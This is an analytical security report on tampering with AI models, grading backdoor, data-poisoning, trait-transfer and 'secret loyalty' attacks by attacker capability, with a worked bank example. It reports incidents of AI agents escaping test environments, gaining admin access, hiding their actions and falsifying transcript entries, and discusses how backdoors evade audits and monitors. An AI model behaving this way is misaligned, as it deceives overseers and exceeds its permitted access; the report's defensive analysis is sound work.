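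Apollo Research's policy memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that organisations should treat AI models as possible insider threats. It defines an insider by authorised access and actions that cause damage, regardless of intent. Most American government rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover AI models. Apollo Research cautions that a model that misbehaves in a controlled test will not necessarily do so in ordinary use.

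OpenAI's staff probably reacted less strongly to the agents' activity than they would have to the same activity from an unknown person. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. They shut down the affected service on 5 July after finding signs of a serious compromise, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

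Apollo Research goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Fear of prison does not restrain a model, and a developer can run thousands of copies with the same bad disposition. But METR could read the agents' reasoning step by step, which no employer can do with an employee. Even that record needs protection, because agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

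According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

After these events, Banerjee and Aarne's judgement that current models probably cannot attack a model's integrity is partly out of date. They worry most about an agent that tampers with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control of servers in the company's research environment, along with credentials for the system that builds and tests its software. That is close to the access such an attack would need. But these agents too were in a cybersecurity test, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence a future model.

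An AI agent might be able to tamper with a new model without breaking in, because developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones. An older model's traits can pass to the new model through this text, most effectively when the two share a base model, as successive versions from one developer may. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to record which model produced each training example.

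### AI help for weaker attackers

Banerjee and Aarne expect better AI tools to let many moderately skilled attackers do what once took the resources of a state. RAND's levels are based on how many people and how much expertise an attacker has, but someone directing a few hundred capable agents would need few people and little expertise. In its report on the breach, OpenAI warns that attackers may start using groups of agents like those in July.

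A hobbyist could not have bought access to the July agents, because the research model was never for sale. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A weaker attacker would need a similarly capable model without those safeguards, whether stolen, leaked or openly released. Protecting one company's weights from theft may therefore help protect other companies' models from tampering.

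Such help would meet some attack requirements better than others. Expert skill accounts for 6 of the 29 points of attack potential estimated earlier for a harmful backdoor that survives a developer's later training. An agent that supplied all the skill would lower the total to 23, which is still rated High, because the attacker would also need computing power, sensitive information and a way into the training data. An agent that could break into the developer's systems might also provide the information and the way in, but it could not make the planted behaviour profitable.

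The number of attempts matters too, but less when the attempts are not independent. Ten independent attempts with a one in five chance each would probably bring at least one success. But attempts by ten copies of the same model are not independent, and if they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of any success would still be only 20 per cent. The July agents were probably somewhere in between, because they shared what they learned. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to find something out for the others.

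## The four published results graded by every framework

Pretraining poison, the sleeper agent, narrow fine-tuning and trait transfer each get different grades from different frameworks. The grades below are this report's own judgements, based on the frameworks' published definitions. None comes from RAND, MITRE or the researchers who ran the experiments, and another evaluator could reasonably move most of them by a level.

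Each result has four possible targets: the attacker's private copy of a model, a model people download from a public site, a model an ordinary company has fine-tuned for its own product, and a frontier developer's model. Tampering with a private copy shows only whether the attacker can get the necessary know-how and resources.

The effort scores use the Common Criteria points table. The numbers in each sum stand for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment, in that order. The frontier columns assume the attacker wants a harmful behaviour that lasts through later training.

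| | Private copy | Frontier model, outsider | Frontier model, insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining poison | 2+3+0+0+4 = 9, Basic | 2+6+7+10+4 = 29, Beyond High | 2+6+0+1+0 = 9, Basic |
| Sleeper agent | 4+3+0+0+4 = 11, Enhanced-Basic | 7+8+7+10+4 = 36, Beyond High | 4+6+0+1+0 = 11, Enhanced-Basic |
| Narrow fine-tuning | 1+3+0+0+0 = 4, Basic | 4+8+7+10+0 = 29, Beyond High | 1+6+0+1+0 = 8, Basic |
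| Trait transfer | 2+3+0+0+0 = 5, Basic | 7+8+11+10+4 = 40, Beyond High | 2+6+0+1+0 = 9, Basic |

In the insider column, the knowledge, access and computers that come with the job score zero or close to zero. This departs from the published method, which scores information by how closely the developer guards it, regardless of who already has it. Outsiders score 8 for expertise when they would have to both break in and train models.

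### Pretraining poison

An OC1 attacker can attempt this attack, because writing and posting a few hundred documents takes days and costs little. The attacker needs only black-box knowledge and the ability to post on the public web.

Testing the poison first costs more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so pretraining the largest model that Hu and colleagues used, with 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, one run takes about 1,700 chip-hours and costs about $5,000. OC2's budget of $10,000 covers one run but not a series of trials, so a tested attack belongs at OC3.

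The closest ATLAS entries are Training Data Poisoning and the supply-chain entry for data, both of which MITRE labels Realized.

Nobody has much reason to poison the training data of a private copy, since fine-tuning is quicker. A hobbyist could try to poison a frontier developer's data, a state could try with some idea of its chances, and an insider could add the poisoned text after the filters have run. A public or company model is exposed mainly through the base model it was built on, and the backdoor must also survive the company's own fine-tuning. Using a larger model may not reduce the risk. A study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from a little poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

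### Sleeper agent

Building a sleeper agent on a private copy of a model seems to need OC2, since one person with some machine learning skill could do it in a few weeks. Planting one in a company's model takes OC3 if the attacker already works there. An outside agency that has to recruit an insider first would need OC4, or OC3 if bribery worked.

The original team had full knowledge of its model. Someone working from open weights has grey-box knowledge, as does an employee who knows only part of the developer's plans for later training. The attacker must be able to write to the weights or to a substantial share of the fine-tuning data. ATLAS covers this under Poison AI Model, which it labels Demonstrated.

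A public site suits this attack best. The altered model behaves normally for everyone who doesn't use the trigger, so downloaders have no reason to complain. A hobbyist with the right skills could upload one, and the criminals behind the fake OpenAI page have shown how to attract downloaders. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks on the software supply chain, including poisoned open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 up. In RAND's 2024 study, supply-chain compromise scored only 1 at OC1. The scores may differ partly because the newer study separates software attacks from hardware attacks, which its experts thought much harder for weak attackers. Both studies rated theft, so their scores are of little use for judging whether a backdoor would last.

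The likely attackers of a company's fine-tuned model are employees, data vendors and the base model's supplier. For a frontier developer, they are insiders, states that recruit insiders, and possibly AI agents with access to the training systems.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Of the four results, this one needs the fewest resources to repeat. The data is public and a small adapter is enough, so OC1 suffices for a private copy. The attacker can do it with grey-box knowledge, since GPT-4o was fine-tuned in the original study without access to its weights.

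The difficulty in tampering with someone else's model is supplying a large enough share of its fine-tuning data. In the experiments, bad examples made up all or most of the fine-tuning set. A small company's set might have only a few thousand examples, and one employee or vendor could write nearly all of them. A frontier developer's set is far larger and comes from many people. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than public text, because developers expect attacks from outside. Weaker vetting helps an insider add bad examples, but the resulting model would still have to pass the developer's tests, and an assistant that praises violence would probably fail.

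The attack therefore suits someone who wants to embarrass a company more than someone who wants to spy on its customers. A disgruntled employee is the obvious candidate. A hobbyist could upload such a model to a public site, but the model's first users would notice.

In ATLAS this act falls under Poison AI Model (Demonstrated) if the attacker runs the training, and under Training Data Poisoning (Realized) if the attacker only supplies the examples.

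### Trait transfer

A hobbyist with the published code could repeat trait transfer on a private copy, so that too is OC1. To use it against others, an attacker needs the victims to train on a teacher model's output and should know which base model the victims started from. MITRE lists identifying the base model separately, as Discover AI Model Family, and notes that documentation or the model's replies to carefully chosen questions may reveal it. MITRE rates that entry only Feasible, but it rates Training Data Poisoning, which covers the rest of the attack, as Realized.

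The best target is a company that builds on a well-known open model and buys or downloads training examples written by another model. A data vendor, or anyone who publishes a data set that others adopt, could supply tainted examples. A frontier developer is the worst target for an outsider, who has no copy of its private base model, but its insiders and its own earlier models are better placed to carry out the attack.

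The base-model requirement may be weaker than these grades assume. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the Phantom Transfer experiments, in which Draganov and colleagues prompted a Gemma-3 model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country, then fine-tuned other models on the answers. Even GPT-4.1, from a different company, expressed more fondness for the United Kingdom afterward, and having another model paraphrase every answer did not prevent this. If the same method transferred harmful dispositions, the outsider's effort score would fall only from 40 to about 36, which is still Beyond High, because the attacker would still need to know how the developer selects its data. Public data sets would be affected more, since one tainted set could work on many unrelated models.

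### The grades side by side

| | Pretraining poison | Sleeper agent | Narrow fine-tuning | Trait transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest OC level** | OC1 to attempt; OC3 to test first | OC2 for a private copy; OC3 for a company's model | OC1 for a private copy; OC3 for a company's model | OC1 for a private copy or a public data set; OC3 for private data |
| **Knowledge** | Black-box to attempt; grey-box to plan for the filters | Grey-box with open weights | Grey-box | Grey-box, chiefly the base model |
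| **Write access** | Public web | Weights or fine-tuning data | Most of the fine-tuning data | Training data written by a model |
| **ATLAS entry and maturity** | Training Data Poisoning: Realized | Poison AI Model: Demonstrated | Either of those two | Training Data Poisoning: Realized; Discover AI Model Family: Feasible |
| **Effort, private copy** | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | Basic |
| **Effort, frontier model** | Outsider Beyond High; insider Basic | Outsider Beyond High; insider Enhanced-Basic | Outsider Beyond High; insider Basic | Outsider Beyond High; insider Basic |
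| **Who: private copy** | Anyone who can rent computers, to little purpose | A hobbyist skilled in machine learning | A hobbyist | A hobbyist |
| **Who: model on a public site** | Anyone, if its developer collects their text | Skilled hobbyists, criminals, states | A hobbyist, but users would soon notice | Publishers of data sets |
| **Who: company's fine-tuned model** | Mostly by way of its base model | Employees, data vendors, the base model's supplier | Employees, data vendors | Data vendors, publishers of data sets |
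| **Who: frontier developer's model** | Hobbyists could try; states and insiders could do better | Insiders, states that recruit them, perhaps AI agents | Insiders, with a high risk of discovery | Insiders, perhaps the developer's own earlier models |

### Why the grades disagree

Pretraining poisoning rates OC1 on the OC scale and Beyond High on the effort scale. The OC grade covers what it takes to attempt the attack, while the effort score covers an attack planned well enough that the attacker can expect it to work. A defender needs both ratings because together they suggest that many people may try but few will succeed.

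The frameworks disagree in a second way about the sleeper agent. Its effort score falls from 36 to 11 when the attacker already works for the developer, but RAND's scale barely reflects this difference because it puts insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3. The gap in effort scores is just as wide for narrow fine-tuning and trait transfer, so in three of the four cases, working for the developer matters more than the attacker's budget. Pretraining poisoning is also easier for an insider, but it is the only one of the four attacks that an outsider can attempt without anyone's cooperation.

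ATLAS disagrees with the other scales for a different reason, which is that the four results get higher labels from broad entries that also cover unrelated incidents. Part of trait transfer carries the highest label, though it has perhaps the weakest evidence of use outside a laboratory. If each result had its own entry, most would be only Feasible by MITRE's own definitions. Narrow fine-tuning might reach Demonstrated, because it was tested on GPT-4o, a commercial model.

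The attacker's knowledge matters most for trait transfer, so a company could keep the name of its open base model private. That would take little effort, but it would not stop a vendor who has to be told the name.

None of the four frameworks measures what an attacker gains, so none would distinguish a backdoor that produces harmless gibberish from one worth millions to a spy. Only the wider threat models of adversarial machine learning measure whether the tampering survives. RAND's levels also leave out machine-learning skill, ATLAS leaves out cost, and the terms "white-box" and "black-box" cover only what the attacker knows about the model.

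### The dispute over secret loyalties

The hardest model to build would be one with a secret loyalty, which covertly serves one party (the principal), such as a government, a company or an executive. Loyalties differ in how many situations trigger them and in how much the model decides for itself. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects because one trigger leads to one action. The most dangerous kind of loyalty would make the model look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods. None of the four results produced such a model, and researchers disagree about how hard it would be to build and how well defenders could cope.

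Advocates of a research programme on the subject argue that the components already exist. Attackers can afford to poison web text, hidden behaviours can survive safety training, and traits can pass through filtered data. Lamerton and Roger (2026) also built a narrow version by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under certain conditions. Under realistic limits on access, auditors who could only question the models could not tell them from clean ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what form the loyalty took.

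This is good evidence that a narrow loyalty can escape an audit conducted from outside. It is weaker evidence about broad loyalties, because nobody has shown that the separate components work together in one model. The programme would have researchers build models with broader loyalties to find out, which again raises the problem that attackers could copy published methods. One compromise is to publish what auditors learn from these models but not how to make them.

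*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that existing research on backdoors won't be enough to deal with secret loyalties. A standard backdoor produces behaviour the attacker chose in advance, and detection methods such as Neural Cleanse depend on this. Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change to an input that would push a model towards each possible answer, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a planted shortcut. An attacker who plants a loyalty chooses only a goal, and the model has to work out what would serve it and whether acting is worth the risk. Such a model may have no shortcut to detect, because no fixed feature of the input triggers its behaviour.

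The same post sees some advantages for defenders:

- A general goal probably takes more poisoned data to instil than a simple link between trigger and response, which would give filters more chances to catch it.
- Only so many parties are plausible principals, so auditors can test for loyalty to each, although each test is expensive.
- A model that weighs up whether to act may leave traces of that reasoning even when it decides to wait.
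- A loyalty that is to matter for long must pass to later models, and it can only do so through the systems that train them. Defenders can watch those.

The claim about data is the most disputed. One commenter on the post argues that a large model already contains information about the Chinese Communist Party, its goals and how a secret supporter would behave, so training only has to connect that information to a cue. The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details of Adolf Hitler, without his name, and the model then answered as Hitler when a prompt asked for a certain format. The author agrees that training doesn't need to supply the facts, but replies that knowing how a loyal agent behaves is different from reliably pursuing that agent's goals. The author adds that playing a known character is much simpler than long-term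 strategy.

Narrow fine-tuning gives the commenter some support, since a small data set had broad effects. But the resulting model's malicious behaviour was obvious, and a loyal model's would have to be hidden. The result also suggests a problem for the attacker, because a loyalty might spread into behaviour that reveals it. However, neither Phantom Transfer nor the narrow loyalties of Lamerton and Roger seem to have spread this way.

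Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, think the same method of attack could produce either a backdoor or a loyalty, depending on what the model can do. Poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable one to scheme. If so, any advantage that filters have now could shrink as models improve. They also doubt that anyone could instil a sophisticated loyalty through public text alone, because the attacker has so little control over the result. Nobody has measured how much data it takes to instil a loyalty, so an experiment that raised the complexity of the goal step by step would do more to settle this than further argument.

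The optimistic case, made in May 2026, compares secret loyalties with misalignment that arises in training without anybody intending it. It gives five reasons why a planted loyalty should be easier to defend against:

| Claimed advantage | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A defender can run the attacker's method and learn what it leaves behind | The defender knows or can guess the method |
| The list of likely principals is short, perhaps 25, or up to 2,000 if it includes technical insiders | Audits can detect loyalty to a named party |
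| Different developers' models won't share a loyalty, so they can check one another | The attacker reached only one developer |
| An attacker will need an AI system's help, so the request will appear in its logs | The attacker uses the company's own system, and someone trustworthy reads the logs |
| Catching one loyalty exposes the person behind it | Investigators can trace it, and the attacker can't simply send somebody else |

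The first claim, that detection might come with the method, is modest. The second looks weaker after Lamerton and Roger's audits, which failed even though the auditors had a good idea of what to look for. Phantom Transfer is more encouraging, because asking the altered models direct questions sometimes revealed the change when inspecting the data had not. Questioning worked less well when a trigger hid the preference.

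Independence between developers is the strongest of the five for an attack by one employee. It is much weaker for poisoned web text, because every developer that collects the poisoned page may train on it. A vendor that supplies several developers creates the same problem.

The claim about logs depends on a forecast that planting a loyalty will be too hard for one researcher without an AI system's help. An attacker could also get that help from a model outside the company. Tracing the attack to a person would remove a dishonest employee from the industry, but a state could recruit another.

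Both sides rely on monitoring, and attackers can target the monitors too. Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens for harmful content, with so little loss of performance that testers might miss it. The intrusion into OpenAI's research environment in July 2026 suggests that attackers could also reach the systems that train later models.

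A planted loyalty may well be easier to defend against than unintended misalignment, as the optimists argue, but that doesn't make it easy. Most of the five advantages require logs, access controls and independent audits that developers may not have. On the frameworks' scales, planting a broad loyalty in a frontier model would take more effort than any of the four published results. Outsiders would probably need at least OC4 capability, while a senior executive with technical help might need no budget.

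### Combining the frameworks: a worked assessment

The frameworks are most useful in a particular order. Access comes first because it rules out more candidates than any other question. The following procedure applies the frameworks to an imagined bank that built a coding assistant for its own programmers by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 20,000 examples from a data vendor.

1. Describe the harm. The bank fears a sleeper agent that writes exploitable code when it works on payment systems.
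2. List everyone who can write to the model or to anything it learns from. There are four groups: people whose web text went into the base model, the base model's developer and the site that hosts it, the vendor's workers, and the bank's own engineers. AI agents that the engineers use belong on the list if they can change the training data.
3. Note what each group knows. The engineers know the whole fine-tuning process. The vendor's workers may know the base model and the purpose of the data, but not what other training will follow.
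4. Use OC levels for attackers who would first have to gain access. A foreign agency could bribe someone at the bank or at the vendor. The vendor is probably the cheaper choice, and an OC3 operation has a good chance of managing it.
5. Check the list against ATLAS. MITRE warns that attackers can alter the labels that outside services produce, which fits the vendor. It also notes that stolen credentials may allow changes to models in use, and that a template in the model's file can carry hidden instructions. The bank had overlooked the template.
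6. Score the effort, and set aside any attack that is impossible. The base model is already finished, so new web text can't affect it and the window of opportunity is "none". An engineer scores 4+6+0+1+0 = 11, Enhanced-Basic. A vendor's worker scores 4+6+3+1+4 = 18, Moderate, because the worker knows less and has to pay for any tests.
7. Measure survival. The bank can plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of its data, run its usual training and see whether the backdoor still works. It can also plant samples that its data filter should catch, a check that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for detecting a compromised filter.
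8. Ask how each attacker would gain. An engineer could exploit the flawed code directly. A vendor's worker would need to find out where the bank uses it, so that route makes more sense for a state or a criminal group with someone inside the vendor.

If the harmless backdoor survives the bank's training, the engineers come first on the list of threats, the vendor second and the base model third. The bank can't inspect how the base model's developer trained it, but it can compare the file's checksum with the published one and replace the template with the bank's own.

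If a second engineer had to approve every change to the data, the first engineer's access would go from easy to difficult. The score would rise from 11 to 20, which is High, unless the two worked together. The bank could ask the vendor for a record of who or what wrote each example, and have a different company check a sample.

Both measures apply to only one group. The bank could instead have another developer's model review the code the assistant writes before anyone uses it, and run the same security tests on that code that it already runs on code written by people. These checks would work whether the backdoor came from an engineer, the vendor or the base model, so the bank should introduce them first. They won't catch every subtle flaw, and the bank should check that the reviewing model doesn't share the assistant's base model or data vendor.
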